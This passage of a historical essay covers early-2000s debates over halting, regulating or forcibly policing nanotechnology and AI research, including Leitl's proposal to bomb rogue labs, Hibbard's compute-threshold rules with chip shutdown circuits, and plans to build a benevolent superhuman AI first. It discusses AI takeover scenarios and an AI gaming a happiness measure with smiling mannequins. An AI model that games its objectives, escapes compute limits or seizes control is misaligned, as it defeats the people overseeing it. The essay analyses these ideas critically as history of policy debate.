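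Kurzweil thought it impossible to give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it was the result of all technology getting smaller, and many projects with different aims were contributing to it. He cited Kaczynski's argument that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, since medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computing. Kurzweil added that a broad halt would mean telling millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled, and would be "economic suicide" for any country that tried it.

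Kurzweil's list gives inspectors and scientists definite rules to work with, but both are rules for nanotechnology, and he considered engineered germs the more immediate danger. The broadcast architecture cannot be applied to germs, because every living germ carries its own genetic instructions. Against germs he relied on regulators, police surveillance and better antiviral drugs. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, also admitted to Congress that such rules would be less effective against deliberate attacks. Joy particularly feared "extreme individuals", so the list does not address his concern unless it is combined with good defences.

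### Driving research underground

Kurzweil's main objection to a broad halt was that the research would continue in secret. Responsible scientists would obey, leaving the expertise to terrorists and other "less responsible practitioners", and defenders would know too little to respond. He gave the example of computer viruses, which programmers had largely controlled because knowledge of them was widely available. By his estimate, the harm from viruses was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. He told Congress that only a totalitarian government could make a halt complete.

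Several others made similar arguments. Vinge had argued in 1993 that a ban would only let somebody else develop the technology first. IEET's *Open the Future* described a different underground, in which secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations would continue the research. Glenn Reynolds, a board member of the Foresight Institute, thought the problem might be too little technology. Dangerous uses could have the advantage in nanotechnology's early days, so slowing down might prolong the most dangerous period.

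The argument is weak when applied to terrorists. If nanotechnology advances through hundreds of commercial projects, as Kurzweil said, a ban would slow the whole field, because a group in hiding could not replace those projects. Open research would help such a group more than a ban would, because the group could copy a finished design instead of inventing one. The argument is stronger when applied to governments, which can pay for large laboratories and keep them secret. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty that Joy admired and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it.

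Kurzweil's point about defence is better because it offers a safer course instead of only criticising Joy's. It depends on whether shared knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. His best evidence comes from computers, the easiest technology to defend. Shared knowledge probably does favour defenders against computer viruses, since a programmer can send out a repair within hours and most victims lose only time or data. Kurzweil conceded in 2003 that he could not have "the same confidence" about biology, because drug regulators slow the people developing treatments, while a bioterrorist needs nobody's approval.

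### Max More on agreement and its price

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), Max More replied to Joy that relinquishment was both unworkable and "ethically appalling". Joy's hopes depended on the condition "if we could agree, as a species", and More answered that six billion people would never agree to forgo such large medical, material and military benefits. He argued that humanity had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Imposing relinquishment by force, he wrote, would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia".

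More left his full argument about authoritarian control for another essay, so the charge of tyranny is only an assertion here. Joy's plan gives it some support, because inspectors with access to every company's laboratories and networks would have enormous power. But Kurzweil's alternative also involved computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and he pointed out that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for particular words. Either plan would reduce privacy, though Joy's would probably reduce it more.

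More continued that if only the responsible gave up research, they would be disarming themselves in front of people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster while also working on protection. Whether he was right depends on whether rivals can invent the weapon themselves. If they can, stopping leaves the careful side defenceless, but if they can only copy it, the careful side protects itself by never creating it, as the Americans had reasoned about germ weapons. Joy needed it to be common that rivals could only copy, but his own description of global commercial competition makes it more likely that they could invent the weapon themselves.

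More objected on moral grounds that people would die because of the delay. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity, and compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. More thought Joy had made relinquishment look like an equally small sacrifice by ignoring the sick and the old.

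By a rough calculation, with six billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average, slightly more than the number who died each year from all causes. If the forbidden technologies would have ended every kind of death, which is a very generous assumption, delaying them by little more than a year would cancel that benefit. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent shifts the balance heavily in favour of Joy's position. But More would not have accepted that result either. He found "mere survival" inadequate and wrote that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds, so evidence about risk cannot settle that part of the dispute.

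### Dertouzos on predicting consequences

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone knew enough to choose which research to give up. His MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) gave two examples from his own field. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to divide the cost of a $2 million processor, and the US Defense Department built the Arpanet, which led to the internet, to avoid buying more machines for its contractors. Both succeeded instead because they let people share information. Even with hindsight, he wrote, nobody can say whether cars have been good for society. He wanted researchers to continue while the dangers were only imagined, and to be "ready to stop, when danger is imminent".

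In the exchange that followed, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied that people need not foresee every use of a technology to see danger in a world where every college biology laboratory can make new pathogens. This is a good answer because Joy's argument requires only one catastrophic use. Waiting until danger is imminent is also risky with something that copies itself, since the first clear evidence might be an outbreak.

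Dertouzos answered that good and evil are in people, not their tools, so the ratio of good to evil uses stays about the same over time. Even if he was right, a constant share of evil people can do far more harm with a self-spreading plague than with an axe, his example of a tool. He made a stronger point when he asked Joy and Kurzweil to separate what they could imagine from what was likely. Assemblers, which Joy expected within 20 years, still do not exist. But Dertouzos also saw no prospect of research leading to intelligent machines, a judgement that now looks mistaken.

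Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them. That history is reassuring only if the new technologies resemble the old ones, and Joy had argued at length that they do not.

### Where Joy and Kurzweil agreed

Joy, the pessimist, and Kurzweil, the optimist, were surprisingly close on the size of the danger. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which is compatible with Leslie's figure. Max More also took extinction seriously, although he thought genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI.

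In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil jointly opposed publishing the genome of the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918. US scientists had reconstructed the virus, and the government had put its complete genome in a public database. In their New York Times article *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish". They argued that making the virus from its genome would be easier than making an atomic bomb from its plans. A bomb in a city might kill a million people, whereas a contagious virus could kill tens of millions.

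Under Joy and Kurzweil's proposal, scientists could keep studying the virus and publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why it was so deadly, but would share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave security assurances. Scientific organisations would agree internationally to limit such publications, and governments would fund "a new Manhattan Project" for defences. The proposal extended Kurzweil's fine-grained approach to germs, which his list from 2000 had left out, and restricted access to the knowledge that Joy had thought most dangerous. It came too late for this virus, and Joy and Kurzweil compared their request to rounding up horses that had already left the barn.

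### How far the essay travelled

The Extropians and the Foresight Institute had discussed these dangers for more than a decade, and More complained that Joy had ignored their work. But none of them had Joy's audience. In its introduction to readers' letters about the essay, *Wired* reported that members of Congress, President Clinton's inner circle, Nobel laureates and schoolchildren had joined the debate. *Wired* had reason to exaggerate the effect of its own article, but *Is Nanotechnology Dangerous?*, an article copied to the Extropians list that November, also described a wide reaction. It reported that the Los Angeles Times and CNN carried Joy's fears around the world, and that the essay felt like "a bucket of ice water" to nanoscale researchers.

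The debate spread to Europe within months. Frank Schirrmacher (2000) discussed Joy's fears and Freitas's reply in *Beyond 2001*. Schirrmacher was a publisher of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, one of Germany's most influential newspapers, and had already made Joy's and Kurzweil's ideas a subject of public debate there. In France, Joy's *Gare aux robots cinglés* (2000) told readers of the newspaper Libération about a talk he had given at a conference sponsored by the US Defense Department.

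Three years later, the essay helped to prompt a congressional hearing, at which Kurzweil and the Foresight Institute's president, Christine Peterson, testified. The briefing paper in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) stated that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but that his article "did energize a debate". The paper also described how little research had followed. In 2001 the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on the social effects of nanotechnology, received few and funded none. The bill before the committee would fund such studies as part of a federal programme to speed up nanotechnology research.

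## Policing AI research by law or by force

Joy proposed inspections and oaths but did not specify what should happen to a laboratory that ignored them. Six months after Joy's essay appeared, Eugene Leitl proposed on the Extropians list that such a laboratory be destroyed, with a nuclear weapon if necessary. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a public agency that would inspect AI projects under democratic law. Yudkowsky opposed both proposals for similar reasons. He thought that outsiders, whether they acted by force or by law, would understand AI less well than the people able to build it.

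### Leitl's argument for force

In September 2000, members of the list were discussing whether an AI would want to be friendly. J. R. Molloy suggested breeding new AIs only from the friendliest existing ones. Leitl (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, answered that nobody would have a population to choose from, because the first AI to begin improving itself in a loop would wipe out its competitors, and all later varieties would descend from it.

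If that is right, one careless project is enough to end human history. A member who signed as CYMM doubted that anyone could prevent such a project, since people could not even stop each other from writing clumsy computer viruses. Leitl agreed that some projects would get through, but argued that severe penalties would deter others and that network operators could detect a self-spreading program early by its traffic. An infected machine sends odd packets to its neighbours, and after a while some of the neighbours do the same. Operators could filter out those packets, divide the internet into segments and remotely restore infected machines to a clean state. Leitl thought that fewer attempts, each with less computing power, would reduce the risk, but did not know whether they would reduce it enough.

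CYMM added that governments had not gone to extremes even against drug producers in the Andes, and were unlikely to do so against 20,000 students in dormitories and living rooms. Leitl replied that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if the threat was convincing, and that this should be the standard response to threats of that scale. He compared himself to the Peacers, the rulers in Vinge's novel *The Peace War*, who suppress advanced technology by force. He also wrote that he disliked where this reasoning led and that there must be "a more constructive way out".

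Leitl defended the idea by comparing two mistakes, in a passage quoted in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (Yudkowsky, 2000). If he was wrong about a project, the result would be "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen", but if the researchers were wrong, everyone would die, on Earth and on any inhabited planet the AI later reached.

This comparison would justify far too many strikes. Suppose a strike would kill 10,000 people out of a world population of six billion. On a simple count of lives, it is worthwhile if the project has more than one chance in 600,000 of killing everyone. Few ambitious laboratories could prove that their risk was lower. Leitl limited his rule to "credible" threats, so its effect depends almost entirely on who decides which threats are credible.

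### Yudkowsky's case for trusting the engineer

In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that one group would create one mind, which would create the Singularity. He thought the nature of technology and intelligence settled this, and that no policy could change it. In his view, voting and laws make sense when people have to deal with each other repeatedly, but the first superhuman AI would be a one-time engineering decision, and the best course was to "trust the engineer who makes it". He asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people inside the building, and argued that a person wise and experienced enough to create an AI was better qualified to decide than a person who merely had weapons. He thought more politics and coercion would only reduce the chance of a good outcome.

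Yudkowsky said he would trust others as well as himself, including Drexler and any successful team that showed a basic concern with Friendly AI. In a correction an hour later, he added that good intentions were not enough without competence. He was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever came first, but saw no alternative except to publish what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first himself.

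The argument has two weaknesses. A decision that people can make only once and cannot correct seems to need more outside checking than an ordinary one. The argument also treats the ability to build an AI as evidence of the wisdom to build it safely. In 2003 Yudkowsky himself warned that people with enough computing power might build an AI without understanding it.

The economist Robin Hanson noticed another inconsistency. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had rejected EarthWeb, a scenario in which markets would combine the judgement of many people and increasingly capable software, because the public could be stupid about emotional issues. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, called this "the Spock theory of who to trust". He argued that if scientists knew better and people realised it, nobody would bet against them, and they would effectively run the market anyway. Yudkowsky preferred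 to give people a future that they would not choose for themselves, even though he had presented his own approach as the one without coercion.

Yudkowsky's replies to the nuclear threat itself were better. He pointed out that Leitl had left out most of the harm a mistaken strike could do. If the strike destroyed an AI that would have protected humanity from grey goo, everyone might die. He also argued that the strike would be deliberate murder, and that other people could use the same rule. Opponents of genetically modified crops could bomb Monsanto's headquarters, and Yudkowsky could kill Leitl on the spot, "because you might slow down AI in favor of nanotechnology".

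Leitl answered that modified crops could not cause extinction, so the rule did not cover them. He said that a person with the power to strike should get a second, third and fourth opinion, but that some errors were unavoidable and refusing to act was also a decision. He did not exempt himself from attack. When Yudkowsky objected that everybody would be free to kill, Leitl replied that everybody was already free to do anything, and that the question was "rather whether they can".

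This reply leaves the decision to whoever has the weapons. Limiting the rule to extinction-level threats does not help much, because the people on the list disagreed about which projects posed such a threat. Leitl thought runaway AI was a worse danger than grey goo, whereas Yudkowsky hoped that AI would prevent grey goo. Each could have classified the other's favourite technology as the threat. Leitl's main interest was molecular circuitry, and Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, told him that this field might be the one to open Pandora's box.

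### Finney's chain of assumptions

Hal Finney thought Leitl far too confident about the danger. Finney (2000), in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, listed what has to be true before a project to evolve a self-improving AI kills everyone:

- The method produces an AI at all.
- The AI does not get stuck at some stage of improving itself.
- It wants to wipe out humanity.
- It succeeds, despite having no body to begin with.

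Finney doubted each of these assumptions. A mind's design might grow more complicated faster than the mind grew smarter, so a smarter AI would find it harder to see how to improve itself. An AI might also find people useful, and the more intelligent side has lost many times in history. He added a fifth assumption to the list, that the outcome would be bad. He wrote that being replaced by a curious and more conscious form of life "may not be entirely evil", though he did not say it should happen.

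If the four listed conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the project would have one chance in 16 of killing everyone. That risk is much lower than Leitl's language implied, but still far above the level at which a strike would be justified under his arithmetic. Finney's argument therefore does not refute the arithmetic, but it does support waiting, because evidence about the first two conditions would appear as the research progressed, and a strike cannot be undone. Finney wrote that you have to be "awfully sure of yourself" to consider final actions against such an uncertain threat.

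### A milder regime and a hardware threshold

Leitl admitted that the debate had driven him to a position he had never dreamed of holding. When Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins pressed him for a practical plan, Leitl (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, made the much less dramatic proposal of treating dangerous research as engineers treat other high-risk projects. Professionals in each field would write their own rules, as the Foresight Institute had begun to do, and society would apply "existing ways of dealing with deviants" to people who refused. He expected this to be "nasty, violent and responsible", and to reach its limits early because heavy enforcement makes people rebellious and soon does more harm than good. He aimed only to reduce the number of "potential apocalyptic nuclei" during a dangerous period.

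He wrote that governments should leave AI research alone until something came close to being a threat, especially as the field was already doing badly. He expected the danger to become relevant in two to three decades, between about 2020 and 2030.

Leitl was willing to wait because he thought hardware limited AI as much as software did. Below some level of storage and speed, "even provably optimal software" could not exceed human intelligence, so regulators would not need to read anybody's code until sufficiently powerful computers existed. Leitl did not say where this threshold lay, but he thought the internet as a whole already had enough capacity. A program that spread from machine to machine could therefore pass the threshold even if no single computer did, which is why he cared so much about defences against worms. The threshold also protects people only while powerful computers are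 scarce, and Leitl asked how much hardware the average hacker would own by 2020.

Another reason Leitl worried about hardware was that a programmer with enough computing power might evolve an AI without knowing how it worked, just as evolution had produced human beings without any intelligence of its own. He asked the Singularity Institute to reconsider its project, particularly if it planned to use evolutionary methods. Brian Atkins (2000) replied in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that it had no such plans.

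Leitl also wanted people to settle beyond Earth, so that one disaster could not kill everyone. This would require cheap launches, portable ecosystems and large self-copying machines. Settlements would be fairly safe from grey goo and engineered disease, but he conceded that a superintelligence could still reach them. James Rogers shared Leitl's worry about careless developers. In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Rogers (2000) suggested limiting an AI's computing resources until safeguards were ready, and using the money it earned to move people off the planet. He wanted to be watching "from a very safe distance" when anyone removed the limits. Brian Atkins thought an escape into space was very unlikely within 20 years, the most time he expected to have.

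Leitl's last suggestion was a screening programme to identify brilliant but disturbed people early and lock them up. Samantha Atkins (2000), in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, replied that the programme would not work because healthy people also make extremely dangerous decisions. She thought open research was safer because colleagues could recognise dangerous work early. She also doubted that Leitl could get support for his restrictions without first giving researchers and the public an attractive picture of what would follow.

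### The Turing Police

Participants called the imagined enforcers the Turing Police, after the agents in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* who keep AIs from becoming too powerful. When Brian Atkins told Leitl that no such force existed and that he did not see one developing, Leitl answered that "perhaps there should be one."

Brian Atkins (2000) wrote in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* that companies were already advertising "intelligent" software, and that no government was likely to outlaw it once it had become a huge market. A government would therefore have to allow research that improved commercial programs but forbid research that led to general intelligence. To tell the two apart, it might have to "watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet types", and strong encryption would soon make private work much easier to hide.

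Finney (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, thought that Turing Police might well appear. Superhuman AI could take more than 20 years, Finney argued, for several reasons: nanotechnology might be late, computers might stop getting faster, software was improving slowly, and AI researchers had a record of excessive optimism. Meanwhile, Joy's essay was making the public more aware of the danger.

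He mainly argued that progress in AI would be slow and frustrating until people had built a superhuman AI themselves, because self-improvement could not take off before then. People of average intelligence could not work out how to build an AI, he reasoned, or they would have done it long ago, so an AI of average human intelligence could not do it either. In the meantime, companies would sell each improved version, the public would see what it could do, and the ethical problems would enter ordinary political debate. A society that was more afraid than hopeful would then have time to restrict the research.

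The weakest step is the one about average intelligence. An AI could help experts design its successor by writing code or running experiments, so progress could speed up well before any AI was superhuman. Finney was right, however, that AI would go on sale long before then and that governments would take an interest, as present-day AI laws show. Atkins laughed at the idea of a well-informed public. He and Finney both expected AI to become a large business, but Finney thought this would alert people to the danger and Atkins thought it would protect the research from a ban, two effects that can occur together.

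Goertzel had considered a different kind of police in a forthcoming book, and Atkins posted an excerpt to the list. Goertzel wrote that a society of compassionate AI programs would work well until somebody added a selfish one, which would have an advantage over the rest. One solution was "benevolent fascism", a global authority that would let only compassionate programs onto the internet. Goertzel rejected it because nobody owned the internet. He preferred that compassionate programs refuse to deal with selfish ones, though he admitted that selfish programs would learn to disguise themselves.

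### What the restrictions were meant to achieve

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, asked Leitl what success would look like, and how humanity would ever get past the dangerous period if governments outlawed nanotechnology, AI and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). Restrictions that only delay a disaster are worth much less than restrictions that give people time to do something else.

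Leitl wanted to use the time for uploading. Finney quoted a message in which Leitl described an exodus where everyone willing would be uploaded, and governments would then lift all restrictions. Leitl considered uploads less dangerous than AI because they would improve themselves more slowly at first. They would also start out human, so he expected them to keep their compassion for at least the first few steps of self-improvement.

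Finney did not see why this would be safe. One upload might still improve itself faster than the others and gain power over them, so there would be "no safety in being an upload". He wondered whether Leitl merely thought the race would be fairer if many people could start at once. Finney also expected most people to refuse, since the idea repelled them.

Leitl partly recognised another difficulty with the plan. He compared molecular circuitry to genetic engineering, which can cure a child's leukaemia or produce a weapon. Uploads would need molecular circuits, which would also be very useful for building superhuman AI. A computer that can run an upload has, by definition, enough capacity for a human-level mind, so it would be at or near the threshold that Leitl wanted people to watch, and the police would have to go back to inspecting software. Leitl ended by proposing that he and Yudkowsky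 agree to disagree, and hoped that both were wrong about how dangerous the period would be.

### Hibbard on who would choose an AI's values

In May 2003 Hibbard sent the SL4 and AGI lists a critique of *Creating Friendly AI*, the Singularity Institute's main account of how to design a benevolent AI. *Creating Friendly AI* predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It argued instead that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem.

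Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that the researchers would not be the ones to decide. He expected individuals to have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But wealthy organisations would soon obtain the ideas by reading publications, hiring the authors or buying the results. A government might seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's 5,000-dollar desktop. Whoever owned the computer would choose the AI's values, which would be profit for companies and political and military power for governments.

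Hibbard thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He wanted a public movement strong enough to make elected governments regulate these AIs, as governments already regulated cars, household chemicals and pollution. An agency would monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He also complained that the Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a company could define them to suit itself and claim to have complied.

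In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) answered that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was an accident. He argued that anyone who understood AI well enough to give it a chosen set of values could also give it values that were fair to humanity. He found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for anything as "small and mean" as profit or military power. A person who understood less would lose control of the AI, whatever values they intended. People who argued about an AI's values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but only because they might let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it.

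He thought regulation could not help with this, because no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to write them themselves. He believed Hibbard was assuming that AI would develop gradually, that its morality was easy to specify, and that officials could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it.

Hibbard denied having said that regulating AI would be easy, and pointed out that officials regulated nuclear power stations, which nobody expected to be simple either. The comparison shows that governments can inspect difficult technology, but nuclear inspectors know what makes a reactor fail, and nobody had comparable knowledge about an AI's values. Yudkowsky's confidence that a skilled builder would also be generous is no better supported, since a company might learn to make an AI reliably obey its owners long before anyone knew how to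 make it fair to everyone. Selfish owners can be dangerous even without an accident, and those in a hurry to make money are also more likely to have one.

### Whether there would be time to regulate

Goertzel suggested that the two sides disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. Reviews, inspections and laws are useful in a soft takeoff, when AI improves gradually, but a hard takeoff would be over before any agency could act. He expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

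Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He reasoned that people need decades of experience to develop good judgement, and that a superhuman mind might learn faster but also have more to learn. He agreed with Leitl that regulation would be harmful at that stage, but thought it would be needed once there was a breakthrough, probably decades away.

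He saw three possible policies. He considered prohibition, which he attributed to Joy, technically impossible and politically unlikely. He thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible, because people would be frightened once machines began to surprise them with their intelligence, and he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". He called the third policy, regulation, the best of several bad choices.

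Hibbard rejected the familiar objection that rules favour outlaws. He argued that having to hide their computers, staff and network use would slow outlaws down more than the rules slowed anyone else. Honest projects might also have government money. He could imagine a frightened public demanding a safe-AI project on the scale of the US federal budget, then about 2.3 trillion dollars a year. His argument is reasonable if AI needs great resources, but it fails if a small group can succeed through one clever idea, as many in the Institute's circle expected.

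### One enforceable regulation

Yudkowsky then issued a challenge that he said no supporter of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. Three days later, Hibbard (2003) sent a draft in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

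The rule covered any machine that learns, meaning that its responses change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine had to have "human happiness" as its only initial value. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to measure happiness by recognising its signs in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10<sup>15</sup>, or a thousand trillion. He wanted it low enough that no machine below the limit could be much more intelligent than a human, and high enough to leave most other computing unregulated. Harmless learning programs above the limit could apply for exemptions, and courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

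For comparison, Hibbard cited Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest computer, which performed 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. It would have needed to be 25 times faster for the rule to cover it, so the draft would not have affected any project of the time.

Hibbard described a strict and a less strict way to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project, modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb, could develop learning machines above the limit. Under the other, private projects could obtain licences, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied. Either way, the police would look for illegal projects by three means:

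- **Chips.** Computer chips are everywhere, but few factories make them. Every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would contain a circuit that detected when it was part of a large cluster, and shut it down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Governments could also restrict sales of such chips to inspected computing centres.
- **People.** A large project needs many experts, who quarrel, take bribes and inform on each other.
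- **Treaties.** An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections, and countries would agree not to use powerful learning machines for military purposes.

Hibbard himself listed events that could defeat the plan. An AI project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his limit. Or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an AI in Kazakhstan. The second example is a joke, but it exposes a real gap. A PlayStation 2 performed about six billion operations per second, too few for Hibbard's chip controls to cover it, but a million of them together would reach six times his limit for a project. A fixed limit also becomes outdated. A single specialised AI chip now performs roughly as many operations per second as Hibbard allowed for an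 entire project.

Yudkowsky attacked the part about happiness. In a passage that Hibbard quoted the next day, he wrote that an AI could satisfy the rule by drugging everyone or by manufacturing "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The AI would appear to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people, and then it would be too late. He added that if he believed in regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design. He also rejected the idea that elected politicians should have the last word. He wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

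Hibbard replied that only an unintelligent machine would confuse happiness with its outward signs. He compared an intelligent AI to a baby, which first responds to its mother's warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love her as a person as its mind develops. The AI would likewise learn that people are happy when they have families, freedom and meaningful work. The two were still arguing years later, when Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quoted Hibbard's protest that a superintelligence would certainly not mistake tiny pictures of smiling faces for people.

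Yudkowsky had the better of this exchange. The AI he described could know that a mannequin is not a person and still build mannequins, if the program that measured happiness gave them a high score. Training that program on human faces does not show how it would score objects that nobody had yet invented. Hibbard's comparison with a baby assumes that the AI would start with something like a baby's capacity to love.

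But this objection doesn't affect the rest of the draft. An agency could count chips, and license and inspect projects, without requiring particular values, and it could refuse every licence until someone had a safe design. Hibbard's draft met the demand for an enforceable rule better than the demand for a beneficial one. Yudkowsky's complaint about Congress applies to the whole scheme, but he has since changed his mind about government action and now supports an enforced international ban.

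### Weapons, courts and the countries that refuse

Leitl and Hibbard agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted to wait until AI came closer to being dangerous, both paid attention to computing power, and both saw enforcement as temporary. They disagreed about who had the right to use force. Leitl's original rule let anyone with a suitable weapon judge a project and destroy it without giving the researchers a hearing. Hibbard wanted a published rule, judges, exemptions and an elected government that voters could remove, partly for a moral reason. He wrote that people who wanted a safe Singularity for humanity should respect humanity enough to ask for its consent. Leitl's milder plan was closer to this, since it involved legislative and executive power, but he never explained who would control that power.

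Hibbard's law depends on police at home and treaties abroad, and he admitted that a country without regulation would be "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would gradually disappear and that the richer democracies would create a safe AI first. But he offered no way to stop a hostile state that refused inspections and came close to building an unsafe AI, the point on which Leitl's proposal was most definite.

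The Singularity Institute rejected regulation, but it still needed a way to get other projects to build safe AI. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute intended to build the first AI and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked how anyone would make other projects adopt its safe design. If the Institute opposed both laws and force, it had to build the first AI itself or rely on every competitor to cooperate.

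### Hughes's global agencies

James Hughes, a transhumanist who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, tried to fill the gap in Hibbard's plan. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, accepted Joy's fears but, like More, considered relinquishment unworkable. He argued that it would also leave people without defences against natural dangers, such as new epidemics and asteroids. He thought voluntary codes and national laws were useful for gaining time, but inadequate. He wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories in every country, with penalties ranging "from economic sanctions to military force". Force, which Leitl had proposed as a last resort, would be the final step in a legal process.

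Hughes acknowledged that such processes had worked badly. The United States and Russia had refused to accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections in their nuclear treaties of the 1990s. Talks on adding inspections to the biological weapons treaty had failed, partly because the US government wanted to protect commercial and military secrets. Like Joy, he thought the new technologies would need even more intrusive inspections than nuclear technology had.

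Hughes thought a facility "completely irrelevant" to AI and proposed watching the whole information network instead. The companies and public bodies that already fought computer viruses would work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to look for programs that had developed a will of their own. Hibbard, by contrast, had expected AI to appear first in buildings full of expensive machines, and today's most capable systems do come from enormous data centres. Inspectors can find a data centre far more easily than a program spread across the internet, so Hughes may have overstated how hard AI is to police, at least in its early stages.

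He answered the charge of tyranny by arguing that openness makes regulation work. In his view, the greatest threats come from secret military programmes and groups hiding in closed countries, whereas in a democracy trade unions and campaign groups can investigate a laboratory and raise the alarm. This argument supports inspecting companies and governments, but it is less reassuring about monitoring everyone's computers, which campaign groups would probably be among the first to oppose.

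Hughes also disagreed with Leitl and Hibbard about timing. He wanted the agencies to exist before any of the threats did, because humanity might not survive the first disaster. Creating them would take a worldwide movement strong enough to overcome companies and governments, which he admitted would be as difficult as it had been since 1947, when Einstein asked the United Nations for a similar authority over nuclear weapons. Hibbard had predicted that the public would not demand regulation until machines began to show real intelligence. If Hibbard was right about the politics and Hughes was right about the danger, the agencies would already be needed at about the time people started building them.

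## Building a benevolent AI before other dangerous technologies arrive

Inspections, treaties and agencies all depend on governments acting in time. Yudkowsky wanted a small private team to build, without anyone's permission, a superhuman AI that cared about humanity. The AI could then protect people from nanotechnology, engineered germs and any later AI without government agreement, but the team had to finish it before those other dangers arrived.

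### Racing the nanotechnologists

In late 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he was working on AI "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists", according to a reply by Billy Brown that quotes the message. He expected grey goo within a few years unless nuclear war came first. He saw no point in trying to slow nanotechnology down, because that would only put it "in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's".

In January 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler's active shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers but were "a pipe dream" against military replicators. Citing Gubrud, he argued that fear of retaliation would not keep the peace as it had with nuclear weapons, because countries could develop the new weapons with less warning and would gain more by striking first. He concluded that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI". Brown thought that even a nuclear war would set industry back only a couple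 of decades. Yudkowsky doubted that the survivors would do better the second time, because he guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the internet.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this into a programme. He defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as anything that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He thought uploading was too far off to produce such a mind in time. Enhancing human brains with nanotechnology would need machines that work safely inside the body, which would come later than weapons that work in the open air. He thought AI was the easiest option to speed up with money and programmers, and he wanted it by 2010 at the latest. He wrote that people could not be picky "about what kind of Singularity we get".

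At first he hoped to recruit a whole industry by giving away an AI programming tool and letting companies improve it. By 2001 he had decided that a private team could do the work with fewer resources. He hoped to avoid public controversy and was prepared to evade laws against AI research or move the project to Australia or China.

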